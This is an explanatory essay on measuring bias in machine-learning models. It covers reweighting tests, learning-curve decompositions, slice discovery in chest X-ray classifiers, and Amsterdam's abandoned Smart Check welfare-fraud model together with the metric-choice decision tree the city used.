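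The model correctly classifies 80% of these ill patients and 90% of these healthy patients, which gives 160 true positives, 80 false positives and 720 true negatives. Accuracy is 0.88 and positive predictive value is 0.67, as in group B, so T_B is zero for both metrics. The same calculation for group A gives an accuracy of 0.85 and a positive predictive value of 0.89. The difference in prevalence therefore explains both gaps.

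Controlling for the model's output gives a different answer. In the whole population, the model marks 690 patients positive, of whom 560 (81%) are ill. Reweighting by the yes-or-no decision leaves that share unchanged, because all of these patients received the same decision. For positive predictive value, T_B is therefore 0.67 − 0.81, or −0.14. The probability that a patient with a positive result is ill depends on the patient's group, so the model fails sufficiency. Taking the group into account might make the model more accurate.

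The choice of control variable therefore matters, and so does whether the model uses group membership. The table lists the controls that should, in theory, bring T_a to zero.

| Shift | Any model that does not use the group | Best possible model without the group | Best possible model with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs | Inputs or scores | Inputs or scores |
| Label shift | Labels | Labels | Scores |
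| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a combination | None of the three | None of the three | Scores |

The metric also limits which variables an evaluator can usefully control for. The underdiagnosis rate in the X-ray dispute is an error rate among patients with a recorded disease, so reweighting on whether a disease is recorded cannot change it. The evaluator would have to control for the images or the scores instead.

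### Simulations and census data

Pfohl and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data, where they knew which shift was present. For each setting, they generated 70,000 cases in two groups, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the rest. The results generally agreed with the predictions. For models without group information, controlling for inputs removed the performance gaps only under covariate shift or when the inputs almost completely distinguished the groups. Controlling for labels removed the gaps only under label shift, and only for models that did not use the group. Giving a model the group generally improved its predictions, except under covariate shift or when the inputs already revealed the group.

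They then used census survey data from California, for which the true causal structure is unknown. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. They compared six racial and ethnic groups.

| | Income | Public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | about 950,000 | about 730,000 |
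| Lowest prevalence | 20% (Hispanic) | 29% (Asian) |
| Highest prevalence | 50% (white) | 51% (Black) |
| Effect of giving the model race and ethnicity | Small improvements | Better predictions for nearly all groups |
| Gaps after controlling for inputs | Explained to a greater degree | Generally not explained |

The inputs for the income task included education, occupation and working hours. The results suggest that much of the performance gap came from differences in these characteristics, which is a form of covariate shift. In the public insurance task, people with the same recorded characteristics seem to have had different chances of being insured depending on their group. The survey may have omitted something relevant, but the test does not identify what.

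The income results also showed miscalibrated scores for the smallest group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people. Adding race and ethnicity to the model's inputs did not solve this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the original model may have fitted the group poorly because it made up so little of the data.

### Poor models and selected patients

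A value of T_a near zero does not mean that a model is good. In the worked example, a model that tossed a coin would have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 in both groups, and controlling for the label would again remove every gap. Controlling for inputs under covariate shift has the same weakness. If a model does badly on one kind of X-ray because developers gave it few examples, and that kind is more common in one group, this control will attribute the gap to the mix of images rather than to the model's poor fit.

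Controlling for inputs is probably least informative for chest X-rays. Jones and Glocker found that chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.98. If the inputs reveal the group almost perfectly, the people in the population who resemble a subgroup are nearly all members of it. The reweighted population is then almost the same as the subgroup, so T_a will be close to zero whatever caused the gap.

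Selection is a separate problem, because hospitals' data include only people who came to the hospital, and who comes may depend on both their group and their health. One simulation by Pfohl and colleagues kept 80% of negative cases in both groups, but only 50% of positive cases in one group and 25% in the other. Among people whose true risk is 50%, the share of positive cases in the remaining data is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.40), or 38%, in the first group and 0.125/(0.125 + 0.40), or 24%, in the second. The best model for the selected data would predict these risks. It would look calibrated in any test on the same data, but it would underestimate everyone's risk, and the second group's more.

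Some forms of selection are less harmful than others. If selection depends only on the inputs or the group, the best possible model with access to both remains correct for the full population. If selection depends only on the outcome, that model's scores will be equally wrong for every group. If selection depends on the outcome together with the group or the inputs, neither result is guaranteed, and neither a disaggregated evaluation nor T_a is reliable unless we know how the selection worked.

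This may affect the underdiagnosis study, because MIMIC-CXR has race and insurance data only for patients admitted to intensive care, who are presumably sicker than the others. If how patients came to be admitted also differed by race, the performance gaps in that sample could differ from those among all patients. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using their method alongside ordinary disaggregated evaluations, with control variables that reflect expert knowledge of how the data arose.

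### An earlier split into bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) presents an older method that focuses mainly on poor fit. It divides each group's average error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available inputs. Bias and variance are defined by imagining the same kind of model trained on many different samples. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the error of the typical prediction compared with the best possible one. Variance is the error that arises because individual models differ from the typical one.

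Writing N, B and V for the three parts and using 0 and 1 for the groups, the gap in average error is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The parts of the error add up for squared error, but in yes-or-no decisions, variance reduces the error wherever the typical prediction is wrong, because a model that departs from that prediction will be right.

Each part of the gap has a different remedy. A more flexible type of model can reduce a difference in bias, and more training cases from the group with the higher variance can reduce a difference in variance. Reducing a difference in noise requires new inputs that predict the outcome better. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the groups' errors without more information or predictions that are deliberately worse than the best possible. In the example of clear and cloudy X-rays, the whole gap of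 15 percentage points is noise. Controlling for inputs would attribute the same gap to the mix of X-rays, which suggests that the model is not at fault. The older method instead points to a remedy, such as a second scan for patients with cloudy X-rays.

To estimate the value of more data, Chen and colleagues train models on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error, usually of the form

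error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training cases. The first term shrinks as n grows, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose that the error is 0.10 + n^(−0.5) in one group and 0.15 + 3n^(−0.5) in another. With 100 cases from each group, the errors are 0.20 and 0.45, a gap of 25 percentage points. With 10,000 cases the gap falls to 7 points, but no amount of similar data would reduce it below 5.

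One experiment used census records of 32,561 people to predict whether each earned more than $50,000. The model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves implied that even with unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates would remain.

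The researchers then looked for the group with the largest gap. In executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other jobs, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The researchers suggest that the recorded characteristics explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories might help.

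Differences in prevalence could not easily explain the performance gaps in a study of intensive care, in which Chen and colleagues used a model to predict deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic and Black patients died at similar rates, 10.3% and 10.9%, but the model's error rates for them were very different. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

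Noise and bias are hard to estimate when a model has many inputs. In the income data, one method put the noise for men between 10% and 19%, and another put it between 0.1% and 4%. These ranges do not overlap, so at least one must be wrong, but both methods gave a higher upper limit for men than for women. Learning curves are more practical, but they cannot separate noise from any bias that remains with unlimited data.

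Pfohl and colleagues leave extending their method to separate sampling error from unavoidable error for future work. An evaluator could already partly combine the two approaches by plotting learning curves first. If a group's error is still falling steeply, a T_a near zero gives little evidence about whether the model could do better for that group. Both approaches assume the recorded labels are correct, so testing for annotation bias in the underdiagnosis dispute would require radiologists to reread a sample of the images without seeing the original reports or the patients' groups.

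## Finding performance gaps in groups nobody had defined

The X-ray tests in the previous section compare groups that somebody has already listed, such as women or Black patients. A dataset can also contain unlabelled subsets on which a model performs differently and may fail, a problem called hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

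Their best-known example is a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in the NIH collection of chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a tube called a chest drain, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many missed cases had no drain. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, apparently because it had learned to recognise the treatment. The patients without a drain were the ones who most needed a diagnosis, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

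Comparing men with women might never reveal such a fault. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have a collapsed lung, and 80 of each have a drain. If a model finds 95% of the cases with a drain and 50% of those without, its true positive rate is 86% for both sexes. Another metric would not help, because any metric calculated by sex mixes cases with and without a drain in the same proportions.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find hidden subsets. Experts can list the subtypes of a disease in advance and label the test images accordingly. This showed that a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones. However, labeling is slow, and experts may not think of every subtype. A reviewer can instead search the model's errors for a shared feature, as the radiologist did, but may miss rare ones.

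The remaining method is to sort similar images into clusters with an algorithm and compare the clusters' error rates. In the pneumothorax data, 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster with few errors. The same algorithm failed to separate the known subsets in a collection of bone X-rays.

Researchers call this approach subgroup discovery or slice discovery. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (*Domino*, 2022) tested a more advanced version, also called Domino, on 1,235 problems in which they already knew one subset that a model handled badly. Domino identified the subset in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods did so in at most 23%.

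### Fifteen clusters of chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified version of Domino to 223,228 images from an extended edition of Stanford's CheXpert collection. They trained a classifier on 80% of the images to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used another 10% to form clusters and the last 10% to measure the classifier's performance in each cluster.

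The clustering combines two kinds of information about each X-ray. A second model, CLIP, which learned to match ordinary pictures with captions, converts the image into a list of numbers, z, that describes its appearance. The classifier under test supplies its prediction, ŷ. The algorithm then looks for the 15 clusters that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where i runs over images and j over clusters. The exponent γ sets the influence of the predictions. Bissoto and colleagues used a value of 10, so if a prediction is twice as likely in one cluster as in another, it counts 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times in favour of the first. Unlike the original Domino, this version does not use the true labels, so a hospital could assign new patients to clusters before anyone knew their diagnoses.

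The researchers compared the clusters with 17 groups defined by metadata such as age, sex, race, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray.

| | Discovered groups | Metadata groups |
|---|---|---|
| Images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Prevalence of cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.94 |
| Sensitivity (true positive rate) | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
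| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.88 |
| Groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from that of all other images | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

(The detailed results also give an AUC of 0.91 for patients with a pneumothorax, but with a margin of error of 0.08.)

To describe each cluster, Bissoto and colleagues looked for metadata that were much more or less common inside it than outside. The view of the chest and the presence of medical devices had the strongest associations. The view also matters medically, because the heart looks larger when the X-ray beam enters from the front of the body than from the back. Sex had a mild association with five clusters, and only one ethnic category had a significant association with any cluster.

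### A cluster of positive predictions

Cluster A5 has the lowest accuracy, the lowest AUC and the highest sensitivity in the table. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, so the classifier marked nearly every X-ray in it as showing an enlarged heart. But the algorithm had used those predictions to form the cluster. Any set of cases with only positive predictions has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, whatever the patients are like.

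In such a set, accuracy equals positive predictive value, which was 61% in A5. The rounded results for the whole test set imply a prevalence of about 15% and a positive predictive value of about 58%, so the classifier's positive predictions were roughly as reliable in A5 as overall.

Selection by prediction could also explain the low AUC. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients each of the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, so that 10, 30, 70 and 90 patients in the four groups are ill. Its AUC is 0.85. Among the 200 patients with the two higher scores, the AUC is only 0.66, because the easy comparisons between high and low scores are gone. An algorithm that put those 200 patients in a cluster would seem to have found a group on which the model performs badly, although the patients might have nothing in common except their scores. The real classifier had an AUC of about 0.85 on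 the whole test set and 0.67 in A5.

Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in prevalence cannot fully explain the gaps, since sensitivity and AUC do not depend on prevalence. That is correct for groups formed without regard to the predictions, but the predictions helped to form these groups. A5 was also the only cluster whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images. The four clusters with a sensitivity below 0.25 all had a specificity of at least 0.95, as expected if most of their predictions were negative.

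The value of γ matters for the same reason. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), the same team tried several values and found that giving the predictions more influence exposed larger gaps. It chose the last value before the clusters became much less coherent. When the team later replaced CLIP with a model trained on medical images, the clusters had different descriptions, but one again consisted mainly of positive predictions and had the same accuracy and AUC as A5.

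The method can find real subsets, at least when the fault is large. In one experiment, Bissoto and colleagues added two artificial marks to the X-rays, each more common in images with an enlarged heart. The classifier learned to rely on the marks, and the clustering separated all four combinations of them without any record of which images had which mark. To test whether A5 is also a real subset, an evaluator could use the reweighting method of Pfohl and colleagues from the previous section to compare A5 with other X-rays that have the same distribution of scores. Sorting by score could not explain any gap that remained.

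### From a cluster to a group of patients

Bissoto and colleagues reduced the risk of false discoveries by measuring performance on images they had not used to form the clusters and by correcting their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The ranges in the table have no such correction, and small groups are more likely to have extreme values by chance.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured this effect in tests of a language model. The largest gap in error rates was 67 percentage points in the examples they used to find it, but 48 points in new examples. They also simulated searches through 41 properties that had nothing to do with the errors. Their method selected at least one property in 23% of these searches, and in 8.5% when the gap also had to appear in new data. This caution also makes real gaps easier to miss. In simulations with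 samples of 115 to 160 examples, the full procedure confirmed a real gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time.

*SubROC* (2025) compares each discovered group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and prevalence. This method would make the comparison between small clusters and large metadata groups fairer, but it would not solve the problem with A5, because a random group would contain a more typical mix of predictions.

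Even a real gap in a cluster may not extend to the people the cluster seems to represent. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed sets of everyday photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe the kind of image on which a model did badly. They then tested the model on a wider sample of images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on those images than on other images of the same object. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time when based on Domino's clusters, 49% when based on another algorithm's clusters and 35% when based on randomly chosen errors.

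A description that fitted nearly all the images in a cluster was no more likely to be correct than one that fitted fewer. These algorithms look for errors, so they can group together the few failures from a kind of image that the model usually gets right.

Cluster A0 in the X-ray study may be an example. Its sensitivity was only 0.10, and its metadata pointed to men with a high body mass index. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that hospitals could send patients like these to a doctor instead of relying on the classifier. But the classifier's sensitivity was about the same for all morbidly obese patients (0.47) and all men (0.48) as it was overall (0.47). The margin of error for A0 also implies that it contained no more than about 40 images of enlarged hearts. A hospital would need to measure sensitivity for all men with a high body mass index before adopting such a rule.

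In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied an unexplained gap between men and women in the detection of pneumothorax. Their best and worst clusters contained different proportions of patients with chest drains, so they tested whether drains explained the gap. In a labeled sample from CheXpert, 23% of men without a pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 15% of women. When they made drains equally common in both sexes in the test data, the difference in AUC was no longer significant, so the uneven distribution of patients with drains had produced much of the apparent difference between the sexes.

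Some clusters have no such explanation. The classifier found only 22% of the enlarged hearts in cluster A6, which had no strong association with anything in the metadata. The cause could be a visible feature that nobody recorded, or the cluster could just be a result of sorting by prediction. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid unexplained groups by training models to estimate named attributes, such as age or image quality, from the image. They adjust the estimates using a small set of images with real metadata. This makes every group understandable but limits the search to attributes that somebody thought to name.

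Clustering can also miss a fault. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that neural networks learn to ignore incidental properties of an image, so clusters based on the networks' features may not separate images by those properties. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, planted faults in chest X-ray classifiers and tried to recover them. In one test they mislabelled 30% of the frontal X-rays that showed a disease. On average, 67% of the top ten images in the best cluster came from the affected group, but so did 67% of all misclassified images, so clustering by appearance did no better than picking misclassified images at random.

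### Choosing groups for a repair

Discovered groups can also be used as labels for retraining. Bissoto and colleagues noticed many pacemakers in cluster A10 and retrained the classifier with a method that gives extra weight to whichever group has the highest error. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. There were at most 200 such images, so each figure has a margin of error of at least 6 points, and the evidence of an improvement is weak.

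Retraining with the wrong groups can make a model worse. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested four repair methods on four datasets, each with a misleading cue deliberately added to the training data. In the chest X-ray dataset, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs. The cue, a pacemaker, matched the diagnosis in 95% of training cases for one sex and 80% for the other. A model that relied on pacemakers would therefore perform differently for men and women during development, and an engineer might try to fix this by balancing the sexes. In the test data, pacemakers were unrelated to the disease.

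The table gives average results for two methods that change how much each group counts in training. The labels describe the X-ray version, and the other datasets had equivalent attributes.

| Groups used in retraining | Accuracy for the worse-off sex | Gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 0.064 |
| Sex | 0.694 | 0.072 |
| Pacemaker and disease | 0.779 | 0.032 |
| Sex, pacemaker and disease | 0.792 | 0.020 |
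| Random groups | 0.693 | 0.075 |

Balancing the sexes did not reduce the performance gap between them because the training data already contained equal numbers of each. The presence or absence of a pacemaker still matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of cases. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and disease reduced this to 50%, which made the pacemaker cue useless for predicting the diagnosis. Balancing by sex as well helped further because the cases that contradicted the cue came mostly from one sex.

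In the table, the harm from grouping by sex is smaller than the variation between training runs. But across all methods and datasets, the equivalent grouping reduced overall AUC in 10 of 16 experiments, in one case by 0.14. Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to use those groups for a repair.

Retraining on the combinations of cue and diagnosis still helped when half of the group labels were wrong, so an impure cluster might work if it mostly captures the cause of the errors. Retraining on random groups usually did harm. These experiments tested only misleading cues that the researchers already knew. For a cluster like A6, whose images have no known feature in common, a hospital could ask a doctor to review the X-rays, but retraining on the cluster would be risky.

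## How Amsterdam chose fairness metrics for a welfare-fraud model

The city of Amsterdam designed a model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It wrote its own guide to choosing bias metrics and tested the model before relying on it, whereas many of the tests in the earlier sections came from outsiders who examined a finished model. The city later gave its code, documents and summary results to Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which investigated the project together. Lighthouse Reports published the technical analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) draws on interviews with people who built, advised on or opposed the model.

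Normally a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Smart Check model would take over this first screening. It calculated a score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of recorded addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether it had been "investigation-worthy", which could mean a mistake as well as fraud. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to protect people from debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

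### From a list of harms to a metric

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) is a manual for staff who develop such models. It describes six kinds of harm:

| Harm | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allocation | A system unfairly withholds resources or opportunities |
| Quality of service | It works less well for some groups |
| Representation | It shows too many or too few people from a group |
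| Denigration | It produces offensive output |
| Stereotyping | It assigns to a whole group what is true of a few members |
| Procedural | It bases decisions on characteristics that should not matter |

Staff should consider which groups could suffer which harms, discuss this with decision-makers and affected people, and then use a decision tree to choose a fairness metric. The tree comes from Aequitas, a toolkit for auditing models that researchers at the University of Chicago published in 2018. Amsterdam reproduced the whole tree and added explanations and examples.

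| Question | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does fairness concern representation or errors? | Representation | Select equal shares of each group (demographic parity) or equal numbers |
| | Errors | Go to the question about labels |
| Do you trust the labels? | No | Counterfactual fairness: would the decision change if, say, the person's age were different? |
| | Yes | Go to the question about the intervention |
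| Is the intervention punitive or assistive? | Assistive | Compare missed cases, or true positive rates if only a few people in need can get help |
| | Punitive | Choose whose treatment matters most |
| Whose treatment matters most, if it is punitive? | Everyone in the group | False positives divided by group size |
| | People who receive the intervention | False discovery rate: the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged |
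| | People who should not receive it | False positive rate |

Fraud detection is the handbook's main example of a punitive use, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. The tree therefore leads a team that cares about errors and trusts its labels to three metrics. Choosing among them is a moral decision, because each equalises risk for a different set of people.

### What the chosen metric measured

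Amsterdam chose to measure each group's false positives divided by the group's size, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share. The handbook appeared in May 2022, the same month the city first tested the model for bias, so the team may have chosen its metric before the guide was finished. The choice still matches one of the three answers for punitive uses. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and argued that the false discovery rate was too narrowly focused on efficiency.

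The table below applies several of the tree's metrics to the first version of the model. The figures in the first four rows come from Lighthouse Reports, and those in the other three are calculated from them. The last column assumes that being flagged is the harm in the first four rows and that being missed is the harm in the rest.

| Metric | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
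| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| Missed cases divided by group size | 26% | 24% | Dutch |
| Missed cases out of all investigation-worthy ones | 56% | 41% | Dutch |
| Missed cases out of all unflagged ones | 40% | 52% | Non-Dutch |

The worse-off group changes even within the punitive branch. The choice between punitive and assistive is also less obvious than it looks in the tree. If an early check saves people from debt, as the city hoped, a missed error harms the applicant too. A team that took this view would follow the assistive branch and could conclude that the model served Dutch applicants worse.

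The chosen metric also depends on prevalence. With p for the share of a group that is truly investigation-worthy,

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − p).

The figures imply that p was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. If the city had brought both false positive shares to 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch would therefore have been more likely to face an investigation. This counts as fair under the metric because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had done nothing wrong, at least according to the labels.

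A practical argument for the false positive share is that staff need to check only the flagged applications, because the denominator is the whole group. A false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound, and here that information came from caseworkers' own judgements.

The guide also mislabels two formulas, which could lead an evaluator to measure the wrong thing. The City of Amsterdam labels the formula for the share of people selected "positive predictive value". It labels the formula for positive predictive value "equalized odds", a criterion that actually requires equal true and false positive rates. With the figures above, an evaluator who used the formula labeled "equalized odds" would find a gap of 6 percentage points, with flags more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, and would miss the 18-point gap in false positive rates.

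### Reweighting the training data

The city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the chosen metric, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias in the caseworkers' decisions, which is rarely done, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

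To correct the model, the city gave more weight to training cases of investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those of investigation-worthy applicants with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applicants whose cases had not merited investigation. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". In the usual form of this method, each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, and the other applicants in each group are weighted to total 50. Half of each group's weighted cases are then investigation-worthy, so inputs that merely indicate nationality help a model much less.

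The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and of Dutch and non-Dutch ones. The city did not try to correct other differences. The bias against men remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. A city spokesperson said the city's own bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

The gap in false discovery rates also grew substantially. The theorems that explained the COMPAS dispute show that some fairness criteria cannot all hold when prevalence differs between groups. They do not prove that improving one must worsen another, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it describes this kind of trade-off as mathematically guaranteed. The first model's results suggest a simpler reason for the wider gap. Flagged Dutch applicants were already more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done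 nothing wrong, so moving false positives from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants would widen the gap.

Before the pilot, Amsterdam was confident in the model. On its *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

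### A reversal in the live pilot

In mid-2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. (The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.) The bias returned in the opposite direction.

| Screening | Gender more often wrongly flagged | Nationality more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women | Dutch |
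| First model | Men | Non-Dutch |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men | About equal |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, by 22% | Dutch |

Nobody has established why, but chance may have played a part. If half the applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 15% of them, the gap between the sexes would be 3.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 3.6. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier data, or the staff who checked them may have applied different standards. The city admitted that the label was subjective, and a change in how staff interpreted it would alter the false positive share even if the model stayed the same.

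The model also flagged too many people. The city had wanted fewer investigations with a higher success rate, but the model led to more investigations, which were hardly more likely to find problems than those started by caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

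Such a difference can have a large effect. Suppose a model is well calibrated on data in which half of the cases are positive, and a city then uses it on applicants of whom 7% are positive, with positive and negative cases each looking the same as before. At the threshold score of 0.56, the odds that an applicant needs an investigation fall from 0.56/0.44 to 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93, which is a probability of about 9%. A calibration table for recent applicants would show this, but no path through the tree leads to one.

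### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 and later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

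Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission had all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes people on benefits, had not. The council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age, but in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city could not answer this objection with any of the tree's metrics, because they all compare groups, and a model that wrongly flagged 30% of every group would pass.

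Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also thought that adjusting the model could not fix the problem. De Zwart doubted that a city could legitimately judge people by data on past behaviour, and warned that equalising results by nationality could leave a bias against groups such as migrant women. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, was concerned that the model would learn the biases of past investigations.

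Others thought the city had held the model to a higher standard than its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that cancelling it meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, noted that nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. The city had promised a report on that bias but, according to the Pulitzer Center, had postponed it several times. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city would not use AI to assess applicants again.

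The critics and defenders were partly answering different questions. Berkers and Chen compared the model with the process it would replace, which is the right comparison if the city is going to screen applicants anyway. The Participation Council questioned the investigations themselves, and its member Anke van der Vliet said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

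### Questions missing from the trees

Ruf and Detyniecki, at the insurer AXA, designed another tool for choosing metrics, the Fairness Compass (*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI*, 2021). They sort definitions of fairness into independence, separation and sufficiency, the three families from the COMPAS dispute. Their list includes calibration, whereas the metrics at the end of the Aequitas tree all compare yes-or-no decisions, except for counterfactual fairness. Both tools are meant to help people justify their choice of metric. A related position paper, *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021), proposes showing users the path through a tree that led to a system's definition of fairness. This assumes that experts will come to accept a common tree.

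Ruf and Detyniecki's main example is an invented fraud model for insurance claims. One-third of the claims are fraudulent among both men and women. The model wrongly flags 6 of 28 honest claims by men and 6 of 14 by women, so the false positive rate is twice as high for women. The false positive share is also twice as high, at 29% against 14%. The two metrics always have the same ratio between groups when prevalence is equal, so the example doesn't show how the choice between them can matter. In Amsterdam, where prevalence differed, the false positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants but the false positive share was only 29% higher.

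The Aequitas tree includes a question about whether the labels can be trusted but no way to answer it. The City of Amsterdam advises that most datasets have trustworthy labels, although its own label for Smart Check depended on subjective judgements. A team that answers "no" is directed to counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal model that people rarely agree on, as the handbook acknowledges. Demographic parity does not use labels, which the handbook lists as an advantage. But the question about labels comes only after a team has chosen to focus on errors rather than representation, so answering "no" never leads to demographic parity.

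The tree omits several other biases from earlier sections. It has no questions about score shifts, how error rates change with the threshold, or what caused a gap, and it doesn't help with groups that nobody has listed. The handbook addresses some of these problems elsewhere by describing sources of bias in an appendix, suggesting that teams plot errors against important inputs to find neglected groups, and recommending that they monitor a model after launch. Only two of its six harms, allocation and quality of service, clearly connect to the metrics it explains. A team worried about stereotyping or irrelevant inputs would finish the tree without a way to measure either.

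### Whether guides improve the choice

Developers do seem to need help. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) studied 204 software projects that used any of 13 libraries for detecting or reducing bias, and 4,212 posts in which the libraries' users and developers discussed problems. Many of the people posting struggled to work out what fairness meant in their situation, and often asked which method to follow.

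The libraries offer many metrics but little guidance on choosing among them. *Fair Enough* (2021) counts 16 metrics in one toolkit and 45 in another, and reports experiments in which the metrics often disagreed markedly. It proposes grouping metrics that give similar results and reporting one from each group. This would shorten reports, but metrics that agree on one dataset can diverge on another, as the false positive rate and the false positive share do when prevalence differs between groups. *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (2022) presents a decision framework for people who build recommendation systems, based on interviews with them.

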